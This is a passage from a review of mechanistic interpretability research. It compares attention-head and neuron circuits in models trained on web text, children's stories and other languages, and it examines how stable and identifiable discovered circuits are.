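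The specialisation was only partial, and both heads still carried out induction. But a model trained on text without code would be unlikely to develop this division. Two models could therefore have the same number of induction heads but use them for different kinds of repetition. The usual test for induction heads, which uses random tokens, wouldn't show this difference.

### When induction heads form

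Aoyama and colleagues also found a simple law for when induction heads begin to form. If each update of the weights uses $B$ passages of $C$ tokens, the number of training tokens needed is approximately

$N = e^{13.26} \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}$

They fitted this to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. Model size made no significant difference.

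The batch size, $B$, made a large difference. With passages of 1,024 tokens from the same corpus, induction heads began to form after about 53 million tokens when each update used 16 passages, and after about 426 million when it used 512. Induction heads can therefore form with fewer than the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues observed. With small batches, a single pass through TinyStories could provide enough tokens.

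We can't compare when circuits form in two models without knowing how the models were trained. An eightfold difference in timing between a web-text model and a story model could come from batch size alone.

It is less clear whether the corpus also affects the timing. Twenty-nine of the 35 models were trained on CC-100, and the other six, all Pythia models, were trained on the Pile. The same law fitted both groups even though the Pile is far more repetitive, which suggests that the corpus matters little. However, the Pythia models also had the largest batches, so the exponent for batch size could have absorbed an effect of the Pile.

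### Induction heads in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Comparisons of published models are harder to interpret. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed three models, each with about a billion active parameters, through training. Besides induction heads, Xu tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token of a text, regardless of what that token is. According to Xu, OLMo and OLMoE were trained on DCLM, a corpus of filtered web pages.

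| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus, according to Xu | The Pile | DCLM | DCLM |
| Attention heads | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 3.0 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
| Earliest checkpoint | 2 million tokens | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| At least three induction heads by | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| At least half of heads are sinks by | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

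In OLMo and OLMoE, it took 10 to 20 times as many training tokens for half of all heads to become sinks as it took for induction heads to appear. OLMo's share of sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, while the share rose gradually in the other two models. None of the models had a sink in its first two layers at any checkpoint.

Pythia and OLMo differ in their number of heads, details of their architecture and how long they trained, as well as in their corpus, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus, as Xu treats it as doing. There is also only one training run of each, so the contrast could partly reflect the random seed. The comparison between OLMo and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, is cleaner if Xu is right that they share a corpus, but it concerns the effect of architecture rather than of the training text.

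The differences in when induction heads form may not be real. OLMoE's first available checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, so its heads could have formed as early as Pythia's. Xu also gives inconsistent figures for OLMo, putting the first of its final induction heads at 2 billion tokens in one place but saying elsewhere that induction appeared at about 10 billion.

#### A circuit that changes its members

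Xu found that the heads responsible for induction change during training. The Jaccard overlap between the first induction heads to form and those in the finished model was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE, which is low for a single training run.

However, the circuits in the finished models have only three or four heads, so one or two heads make a large difference to the overlap. Different changes can also produce the same score. Pythia lost three of its early induction heads, while OLMo lost none and gained others.

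A head that loses the induction attention pattern can still contribute to induction. In OLMoE, one former induction head had become a duplicate-token head, so a search for heads with the induction pattern would miss it. Ablating it still lowered accuracy on the induction test by 3.1 percentage points, a large drop given that accuracy was only about 4 to 5% before ablation. The three Pythia heads that lost the pattern became attention sinks, and ablating them at the end of training no longer harmed induction.

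If a story model had seen far fewer tokens than a web-text model, their induction heads could differ because the web-text model was at a later stage of training rather than because of the text. One would need to compare several checkpoints of each model and use ablation to test which heads each model depends on.

### Similar predictions from different corpora

Other studies have compared the outputs of models trained on different corpora. The largest, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), covers about 1,400 checkpoints of transformers trained on the Pile or OpenWebText and of Mamba and RWKV models trained on OpenWebText. For more than 110,000 words in sentences from the web, it compares the probability that each model gave the word with three simple predictors: how common the word is, how often it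 follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words.

All the models went through the same phases. At first, their predictions increasingly followed the overall frequency of words. They then relied less on frequency and more on the preceding words, and finally the balance stabilised. At their peak, the three predictors accounted for 86 to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions, depending on the model. But this peak came early in training, when the models mostly favoured common words, so it is weak evidence of what the models could do later.

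The study provides good evidence that language models learn in a similar order, but it measures behaviour, not circuits. After the first 80 training steps, predictions from the transformer, Mamba and RWKV models had correlations of at least 0.93. Yet the earlier circuit comparisons found that Mamba and transformers store information at different positions when they carry out induction.

The two training corpora were also fairly similar. Michaelov and colleagues repeated their analysis using word counts from the corpus a model had not been trained on, and the results barely changed, so the two corpora have much the same statistics for ordinary web sentences. Children's stories and web pages would probably differ more.

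Models trained on OpenWebText generally entered the phases after fewer updates than Pythia models did, although each update used only about a quarter as many tokens. If these phases followed Aoyama and colleagues' law for induction heads, the OpenWebText models would have needed about twice as many updates as Pythia. The difference in text could explain why they needed fewer, but so could other differences in training, such as the learning rate.

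*Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 conference presentation by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, makes a more controlled comparison. They trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed, data order or data subset. The versions gave different probabilities but became more alike as training went on. Despite its title, the presentation reports measurements of outputs, not mechanisms. Subsets of one collection are also likely to resemble each other much more than web pages resemble stories.

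Models that acquire a skill on the same schedule may still implement it in different places, as Trott found for previous-token heads. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports the same pattern for Pythia-14M's ability to disambiguate words. Across random seeds, the skill developed in very similar ways, but the most important heads were in different layers.

### One task in English and Chinese

The closest existing test of whether very different text produces the same circuit compares an English model with a Chinese one. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and in CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of parameters. They translated the sentences and names into Chinese for CPM-distilled.

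Path patching revealed much the same steps in both models, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. The table shows the number of heads in each role, except for previous-token heads, which Zhang and colleagues' diagram of the two models does not include.

| Role | GPT-2 small (English) | CPM-distilled (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 2 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 1 |
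| Name mover | 3 | 3 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 0 |
| Copy suppression | 0 | 1 |

This is impressive evidence for a shared algorithm, because the two models learned from text with almost no words in common and nothing in their training rewarded similarity between them. The evidence supports the middle view better than the strongest form of universality, since the circuits differ in size and in one of their roles. Their role overlap, measured as in the worked comparison, is 8/17, or 0.47.

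That score is hard to interpret without refitting both models. It also depends on how the heads are classified. The copy-suppression head in the Chinese model lowers the logit of the repeated name, but Tigges and colleagues counted heads that lower either name as copy suppression. Merging the last two rows raises the overlap to 9/16, or 0.56.

Language doesn't seem to explain this difference either. Pythia learned mainly from English, but its copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the wrong name, as in the Chinese model, while those in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right one. Two English models could differ in the same way because of their seed, corpus or training recipe.

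GPT-2 small was also better at the task. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.5% of cases, compared with 84.5% for CPM-distilled. The right name was the most likely next token in 97.5% of cases for GPT-2 small and 57.5% for CPM-distilled. Some heads might therefore be missing because CPM-distilled is a weaker model. CPM-distilled was also trained by distillation, meaning it learned to imitate another, larger Chinese model, and this may have shaped its circuit along with its training text.

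Still, these differences make the shared steps more striking. If training on English and on Chinese text can produce the same sequence of roles, training on English web pages and on English children's stories probably can too, provided that both contain enough examples with names.

### Grammar that only some languages have

The evidence for tasks where the languages themselves differ comes from multilingual models. These are less informative about separately trained models, because a multilingual model has a limited number of weights and can save space by using one circuit for several languages. But multilingual models can still show which parts of a circuit depend on a particular feature of the text.

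#### Verb tense

English verbs change form in the past tense, as in "walk" and "walked", while Chinese verbs do not. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to study a single model, Qwen2-0.5B, which handles English and Chinese. They had it complete sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" in both languages.

One group of heads promoted the verb from the first sentence, along with related words, and ablating these heads harmed performance in both languages. Two other heads favoured past-tense forms. They were important in English, where they suppressed the present tense, but did not play the same role in Chinese.

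The difference between the languages was clearer in the last MLP layers. Ablating them cut the model's accuracy at choosing the past form over the present in English from 97% to 47%, about chance. In Chinese, the right verb was the most likely token in about 25% of cases both before and after the ablation. The Chinese result is less convincing because the model could hardly do the task to begin with. Still, the pattern makes sense, since the model uses the same heads to find the verb in either language and adds an English-only step to change its form.

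#### Subject and verb

English and Spanish both require verbs to agree with their subjects in number, though the words differ. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studied how Google's Gemma 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs in each language. The circuits were highly consistent. One attention head wrote a signal for the subject's number into the residual stream, and later neurons used it to promote the matching verb form.

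Ferrando and Costa-jussà also found that intervening on this signal could flip the number of the predicted verb across languages. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlapping lists of heads, because the signal has the same effect in both languages. They found similar behaviour in other Gemma models but did not test other model families. The study doesn't show that an English-only model and a Spanish-only model would each develop such a signal.

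*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar et al., 2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the subject, as in Spanish "hablo" (I speak) and "hablas" (you speak). In four it does not. Swedish, for example, uses "talar" (speak) for every person. English is in between, because only the third-person singular has a different form, as in "she speaks".

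Gidi and colleagues patched each attention head in turn to map which heads mattered for each language. They compared these maps only within the same model. The maps for languages whose verbs change with the subject were much more similar to each other than to the maps for languages whose verbs don't. The English map was closer to those of the languages with changing verbs for "she speaks" than for "I speak" or "you speak". This suggests that the heads a model uses depend on whether the sentence requires agreement, not just on its language.

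Gidi and colleagues also report that when two languages shared an important head, the head divided its attention similarly in both, with an average similarity of about 0.93. High scores are easy to get on this measure, because it splits attention into only three categories (the pronoun, the basic form of the verb and everything else), and the last received most of the attention in every group. Even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

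The prompts were also unlike ordinary text. They required the model to conjugate a verb, and the study kept only the cases it got right. The study patched attention heads but not the MLP layers, where Zhang and colleagues found the clearest difference between English and Chinese. The heads that carry information about the subject may therefore be more widely shared than the parts of the model that turn that information into a verb form.

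English web pages and children's stories share most of their grammar. Both require a model to predict "she runs" but "they run", so the circuit for subject-verb agreement is among the least likely to differ because of the text. Larger differences are more likely on tasks that a model has reason to learn from only one of the corpora.

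## Circuits in models trained on children's stories

Interpretability researchers like story-trained models because they are small enough to study closely and still write readable English. Most studies of these models don't compare them with models trained on web text, and only some use interventions.

### Width and depth

Eldan and Li mainly studied models with 1 to 35 million parameters and one to eight layers. Their largest model had about 80 million parameters. GPT-4 graded each model's story completions out of 10. It also graded how well models trained on stories with instructions followed those instructions. Width in the table is the length of the residual stream vector.

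| Width | Layers | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12 | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.34 |
| 128 | 12 | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.94 |
| 768 | 1 | 7.35 | 7.25 | 5.81 |
| 768 | 2 | 8.01 | 8.42 | 7.97 |
| 768 | 4 | 8.43 | 9.01 | 8.44 |
| 768 | 12 | 8.30 | 9.20 | 8.23 |

Eldan and Li concluded that depth matters more for keeping track of context and width matters more for recalling facts. In one prompt, Alice has an apple and a carrot in her bag, gives the apple to Jack and reaches into the bag again. A four-layer model had her take out the carrot, while a one-layer model had her take out the apple. The one-layer model failed every prompt of this kind but got some factual prompts right. The model with a width of 64 failed every factual prompt but sometimes kept track of context.

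The grades fit this conclusion less well. Doubling the width from 64 to 128 raised consistency by 2.45 points, more than the 1.95 points gained by going from one layer to 12 at a width of 768. In *Regional Tiny Stories*, Patil, Inamdar and colleagues (2025) trained similar models on stories in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali and also found that understanding of context depended heavily on width, improving markedly at a width of 512.

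Adding a second layer most clearly improved how well the models followed instructions, raising that grade from 5.81 to 7.97. Induction heads might explain this gain, since they also need a second layer and would help a model copy a required word from the instructions into its story, but Eldan and Li did not test for them. Their one-layer models could write fairly grammatical stories without an ordinary induction circuit, so fluent writing is weak evidence that a story model has any particular circuit.

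### Attention heads and neurons

Eldan and Li plotted where the 16 attention heads of a one-layer model attended in a short story about Lucy, Tom and a lost banana. Several heads each attended a different fixed distance back. Others seemed to attend by meaning. In one, "the" and "a" attended to "banana", and in another most words attended to the characters' names. Eldan and Li suggest that the distance-based heads help produce words such as "the" and "and", and that the meaning-based heads help produce the words for the story's characters and objects. They did not ablate any heads to check this, so the evidence is observational.

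TinyStories examined which words in 20 stories activated individual neurons most. In a model with 1 million parameters, one neuron responded to pronouns used as subjects, another to actions and a third to adjectives. The neuron with the highest activation responded when a story introduced its main character. Two neurons from GPT2-XL had no apparent role.

Eldan and Li called this preliminary evidence that small story models are easier to interpret. We can't learn much from it about the effect of the training text, because GPT2-XL also has 1,500 times as many parameters as the story model. The test also used only children's stories, so neurons that respond to other kinds of writing would look meaningless.

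Later work suggests that training on stories does not make neurons easy to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) had GPT-4o-mini describe what activated a neuron, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. For three ordinary five-layer models trained on TinyStories, the predictions were right 57 to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained a sparse model in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at once, and the predictions were right 87% of the time. All four models learned from the same stories, so the improvement came from the model's design.

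### Circuits found by intervention

The same sparse model provides the most detailed circuit so far from a story-trained model. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their causal effect on this probability and added them to a circuit until it reproduced 95% of the probability with all other neurons set to zero. This took only 11 neurons:

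- In the first layer, some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to".
- In the first two layers, others respond to hunger or to a named character.
- In the last three layers, the rest pass on information about verbs and promote "eat".

Setting only these 11 neurons to zero reduced the probability of "eat" to about a fifth of its original value. When Korznikov and colleagues also forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. The neurons in this model never produce negative values on their own, so setting the hunger neuron to zero would have been a fairer test. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 other prompts, and 50 neurons or fewer were enough in 14 of them. The median was 12 neurons.

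This is causal evidence, but it covers only part of the computation. The circuits consist of MLP neurons, and the attention heads stayed intact, so the circuits don't show how information about Jack's hunger reaches the end of the sentence. Each circuit also explains only one prediction, not a whole task.

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) searched for an IOI circuit in eight-layer models with about 3 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. They rewrote the usual IOI sentences to suit that dataset, then used an automated method that patches one edge at a time and discards those that barely affect the model's predictions. This left 79 edges in an ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in versions trained to rely on few heads and neurons at a time.

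This evidence is also causal, but Ferrao and colleagues counted edges and did not assign roles to the heads, so their result doesn't show whether a story model finds the name the same way GPT-2 small does. The number of edges also fell by more than half in some versions even though the stories stayed the same, so if a story model has a smaller IOI circuit than a web-text model, the text may not be the reason. Ferrao and colleagues expect real-world language to require more complex circuits than TinyStories does, but they did not test this.

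The best counterpart on the web-text side is a study of pronouns. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, examined how a four-layer model trained on the Pile chooses the pronoun in "The princess lost her crown". They split each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple pieces,

$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$

where each piece reads one direction in the activations ($V_c$) and writes another ($U_c$). They trained the pieces so that any one prediction needs only a few of them, even when an adversary chooses which of the others to ablate. This makes the evidence causal.

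In attention layers, a single piece typically spanned several heads. If the same is true of story models, counting heads could make two similar circuits look different. Bushnaq and colleagues also mention that a two-layer model trained on SimpleStories gave cleaner graphs, though on a narrower range of text.

Their Pile model has about the same total size as TinyStories-33M and the same number of layers. Tracing the princess sentence in both would be an easy first comparison, although the two models differ in more than their training text.

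### Story models alongside other models

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing web-text models with story models. They trained four 12-layer models on web pages and four 4-layer models on TinyStories, translated so that both sets covered English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They then trained cross-layer transcoders, which approximate a model's MLP layers with a larger set of sparse features. Each feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones.

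For each feature $f$, they calculated the share $p_l(f)$ of its activity that came from language $l$, and from this a score for how multilingual the feature is:

$H(f) = -\dfrac{1}{\log 5} \sum_l p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$

The score is 0 for a feature active in only one language and 1 for a feature equally active in all five. In the web-text models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again near the output. In the story models, it was about the same in every layer.

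Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the story models are too small for the pattern to emerge. This is plausible, since a four-layer model has few middle layers, but the training text could also be responsible. The web-text models had three times as many layers and 2.6 times as many parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and text. Training a four-layer model on the web pages would help settle this.

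The evidence for the pattern across layers is observational, but Harrasse and colleagues also ran causal tests. When they switched off late-layer features for one language and added those for another, words in the second language became much more likely. These tests show how a model selects its output language, but not why the story models lack the pattern.

Finke and colleagues compared models that were more alike. They trained a one-layer model with 8 million parameters on the TinyStories collection and another on SimpleStories, then calculated from the weights how strongly each token promotes each possible next token. In both models, many of the strongest links joined two pieces of one word, such as "decor" and "ations". The TinyStories model had more links between whole words, and its strongest link was from the start of a text to "once". About 6 to 10% of its strongest links involved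 stray characters left in the data.

The weights clearly reflect the patterns in each collection. But this analysis involves no intervention and leaves out attention, so it can't detect circuits that move information between words.

Two other studies cover both stories and more varied text. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) studies one simplified transformer design trained on TinyStories and on WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia. On both, attention first concentrated on frequent tokens such as "the" and "a", then lost this focus. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) examines one account of how models learn links between tokens, using TinyStories models and also Pythia with samples of web text. Shared patterns in early training make shared circuits a little more plausible, but neither result is causal evidence about the circuit a model uses for a task.

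### Do story models rely on simple rules?

Children's stories are so predictable that a model might write them mainly from memorised phrases and simple rules about which words follow which. If so, even a complete explanation of how such a model works might not apply much to other models.

The best evidence for this comes from Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. Nguyen tried to match a model's predictions with rules based on counts from its training text. Each rule looks at up to seven preceding tokens and keeps, ignores or generalises over each one. For "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words, and another counts what followed "the", any word and "dog". The probability that a rule gives to token $t$ is

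$R(t) = \dfrac{\text{times the pattern was followed by } t}{\text{times the pattern occurred}}$

For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule that came closest to the model. That rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token 79% of the time on TinyStories and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

These figures exaggerate how well rules explain the model, because Nguyen selected each rule from 378 candidates after seeing the model's prediction, and some would have matched by luck. A single fixed rule, which uses the longest recent phrase that also occurs in the training text, agreed with the TinyStories model only 57% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions, not explanations. The analysis treats the model as a black box and involves no intervention, so it can't show that the model uses anything like these rules internally.

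Eldan and Li also found direct evidence that story models do more than repeat phrases. They gave models roughly the first 40% of 100 training stories and had them complete each one. Most of the four- and five-word sequences in the completions appeared nowhere in the training stories. However, Eldan and Li could not rule out that the models were filling in more abstract plot templates.

In the sentence about Jack, "hungry" is the eighth word from the end, just outside the window of Nguyen's rules if each word is one token. Changing the hunger neuron still changed the prediction, so the sparse model was using information that those rules don't cover. "Hungry people look for something to eat" could still count as a simple rule, but one that applies to a concept and reaches further back. Nguyen suggests that larger models may use rules of this kind, based on categories of words.

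Simple rules probably account for many of a story model's predictions, particularly within common phrases. They are less likely to explain how it keeps track of characters. In "Tom and Lily went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", "Lily" is too far back for a seven-token rule to use. But such a rule could still produce the right answer if Tom often gives things to Lily in the training stories. A test of IOI in a story model should therefore include pairs of names that never occur together in its training text.

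Nguyen's rules also matched most of the Wikipedia model's predictions, so web-text models may not work in a completely different way. The gap of 11 percentage points is hard to interpret because the Wikipedia model had 1.4 billion parameters and the TinyStories model had 160 million. If both kinds of model use simple rules for common phrases, findings about how story models implement those rules could carry over. Findings are least likely to carry over on tasks where a rule works in stories but fails in more varied text, because a story model could get the right answer by recalling a common phrase, while a web-text model needs a general circuit.

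### Stories written by web-text models

One problem with comparing TinyStories with web text is that the two are not independent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, and GPT-4o-mini generated SimpleStories. All three were trained largely on web text, so a model trained on these stories learns to imitate the output of models trained on web text.

This could make circuits look more universal than they are. If GPT-4 repeats names in a certain way because of its web training data, its stories will contain that pattern. A model trained on those stories might then develop the same circuit as a web-text model, even though a model trained on human-written stories would not. The effect is probably weaker than in distillation, where the new model usually learns from the older model's full probabilities instead of only the finished text. The prompts also restricted the stories to simple words and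 plots, which left out much of what the older models had learned.

The source of synthetic stories seems to affect the models trained on them. Patil and colleagues found that models trained on stories GPT-4o-mini wrote directly in an Indian language performed 15 to 30% better than models trained on machine translations of TinyStories. They measured the models' behaviour, not their circuits. The writing model and prompt also affect which phrases recur in the stories. Finke and colleagues found "took a deep breath" in 7.5% of SimpleStories, while 16.5% of TinyStories contain "a little girl named".

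Eldan and Li compared story models with GPT-2 by having GPT-4 grade their completions. GPT-4 had also helped write the stories, so its grades may partly reflect how closely a completion resembles its own writing.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have traced the circuit for the same task in both a web-text model and a story model and compared the two. The experiment would need models with the same architecture, tokenizer, optimiser, batch size and context length. Eight layers would leave room for the chain of heads that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification (IOI).

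The tokenizer should learn its vocabulary from equal amounts of each corpus, so that it doesn't favour one. This matters because Finke and colleagues improved a story model's coherence by 26.7 points out of 100 with a tokenizer designed for their stories.

Two corpora would be enough to answer the basic question, but synthetic stories and web text are not independent, so the comparison also needs a third corpus of children's books by human authors. The web pages should date from before chatbots became common.

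| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Web pages and human-written children's books | Subject and style |
| Human-written and synthetic children's stories | Mainly who wrote them |
| Web pages and synthetic stories | Both |

If models trained on synthetic stories resembled the web-text models more closely than models trained on children's books did, the dependence would be a likely cause. The books would have to be fairly modern, because old-fashioned language could also produce differences. TinyStories has about 480 million tokens by Nguyen's count, and the books would probably provide the least text, so researchers should cut all three corpora to the size of the smallest and train on each for the same number of passes.

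Each corpus needs at least five training runs with different random seeds, for a total of at least 15 models. Using the same seeds for every corpus would let researchers compare each web-text model with models that started from identical weights but trained on other text. Researchers should save checkpoints throughout training so that they can compare models at equal task performance as well as after equal amounts of text.

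The tasks have to be ones that all the models can do, with one deliberate exception:

| Task | Example | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | a repeated sequence of random tokens | the token that came next before |
| IOI | "Tom and Lily went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" | Lily |
| Pronoun | "The princess lost" | her |
| Agreement | "The dogs in the garden" | are |
| Closing brackets | "The park (which was near the school" | a closing bracket |

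The exception is the task of closing brackets, since brackets are common in web pages but presumably rare in children's stories. If the comparison found no difference between the models' circuits even on this task, its methods would probably be too insensitive to detect an effect of the training text. For the other tasks, researchers should write down in advance what they expect each intervention to do.

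Training the 15 models would take little compute. Finke and colleagues trained each of their story models, the largest of which had 35 million parameters, in at most 12 hours on one graphics processor, so 15 similar runs would take at most 180 hours. Tracing four or five circuits in each model would take far more work, although automated searches could do much of it.

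## What a match or a mismatch between circuits shows

If researchers ran this experiment and found the same kinds of heads doing IOI in web-text and story models, they might conclude that the algorithm is universal. If they found different heads, they might conclude that the training text determines which algorithm a model learns. The strength of the evidence for either conclusion depends on how likely the same result would have been if that conclusion were false. Researchers searching for circuits can find a match between models that work differently, or a mismatch between models that work the same way.

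### Different tasks, similar circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and Boolean logic, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. A task's circuit consists of the components that rank in the top 10% by estimated effect on the answer in at least half of 1,000 examples.

The circuits were consistent by this measure. With EAP-IG, the method that Tigges and colleagues used, a median of 88.6% of the components selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit. But they were not specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did.

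The shared components were mostly MLP layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. One of the three attention heads was an attention sink, and the other two attended to the words that mattered for each task. Such components are probably necessary for almost anything the model does.

Circuits made of individual neurons were specific, with a gap of 29.4 points instead of 0.7, but only about 4% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit.

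A web-text model and a story model could therefore share most of their IOI components only because both need them to process any text. To check this, researchers could trace the circuit for an unrelated task, such as closing brackets, in both models. If one model's IOI circuit resembled the other's bracket circuit as closely as it resembled the other's IOI circuit, the match between the IOI circuits would not be evidence of anything specific to IOI.

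The choice of prompts can also make two mechanisms look like one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports circuit searches in Llama 3.1 8B on datasets that mixed two tasks. For some pairs of tasks, the circuit explained each task about as well as a circuit found on that task alone, even though a circuit found on only one task explained the other poorly. The effect was marginal for one pair that included IOI and absent for another. A search returns one circuit for any set of prompts, so finding a single circuit for a broad task isn't evidence that the model uses a single mechanism.

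Still, an overlap between tasks can reflect a shared computation. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. In Colored Objects, the model reads about objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the color of one of them. Of the 32 heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. Both circuits use the same name movers, which three inhibition heads steer away from the wrong name in IOI and three "content gatherer" heads steer towards the right color in Colored Objects.

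The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the colors instead of focusing on the wrong ones. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit.

The intervention result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% figure, which depends on the cut-off for including a head. However, the intervention supplied the signal that the inhibition heads lacked, so it shows how later heads use that signal but does not show that GPT-2 Medium could have produced it for this task.

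### One task, different circuits

Different search methods can also find different circuits for the same task in the same model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its searches with relevance patching, which uses a different rule to pass importance scores back through the layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So researchers who used one method on a web-text model and the other on a story model could expect an overlap of about 0.23 even if the two models were identical.

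Using one method throughout reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled their prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. Across three tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama 3.2 models, the circuits for a given task and model overlapped by 0.56 on average. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

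Changing the method's settings reduced the overlap much further, to as little as 0.07 for IOI in one Llama model. But the IOI circuits in that test had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. There is little reason to expect overlap between two circuits that both explain a model badly.

In the largest test of this kind, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of search objectives, types of ablation, corrupted prompts, performance measures and thresholds, all taken from published code. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones.

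Differences in size account for part of this mismatch. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a 10-edge circuit can't overlap with a 10,000-edge one by more than 0.001. But even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in whether the early, middle or late layers mattered most.

#### Do the differences matter?

Circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues from its study of copying. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model in the study, circuits found with tokens of different frequencies overlapped by 0.366, only slightly less than the 0.385 overlap between circuits from two searches with tokens of the same frequency.

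Mahale rejects this explanation for IOI. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts, but their agreement was barely better than chance (0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time. Two circuits that give random answers will agree no better than chance, however the full model works. Agreement also stayed low among circuits that were right about 95% of the time, which is harder to dismiss, although such circuits make few errors to compare. Nearly all the circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy, so they are better evidence on whether good circuits are interchangeable.

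### A circuit that outperforms its model

Even a circuit that passes the usual tests may not work as described. For example, GPT-2 small usually gives the right name even when both names are repeated. To investigate how, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added one or two sentences about Mary before "John gave a drink to" and measured the logit difference in favor of "Mary".

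| Times "Mary" appears | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The original circuit includes the paths that detect the second "John" but not the ones that would detect a second "Mary", because ordinary IOI sentences have no second "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the intact model's information that "Mary" is repeated too, so the later heads can suppress only "John".

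Restoring the missing paths brought the circuit's behavior much closer to the model's. The new circuits used the same 26 heads as the original and added 10 or 20 edges to its 110. So the heads generalized very well, but the rule "discard the repeated name" did not. GPT-2 small also did better when the right name came first. One of its previous-token heads, 2.2, attended mostly to whichever name came first, so the model seems to use the order of the names as well as repetition.

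A comparison between a model trained on web text and one trained on stories should include sentences that repeat both names, and should check each circuit against the full model it came from.

### More than one explanation can fit

More prompts or better estimates might make unstable searches more reliable. A deeper problem is non-identifiability, which means that several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, however much data one has. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for it in networks that were small enough to check exhaustively and computed logic functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

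They tried two strategies on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons:

1. They tested the possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, which makes 45,543 in all.
2. They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To count, swapping those neurons' values between inputs had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

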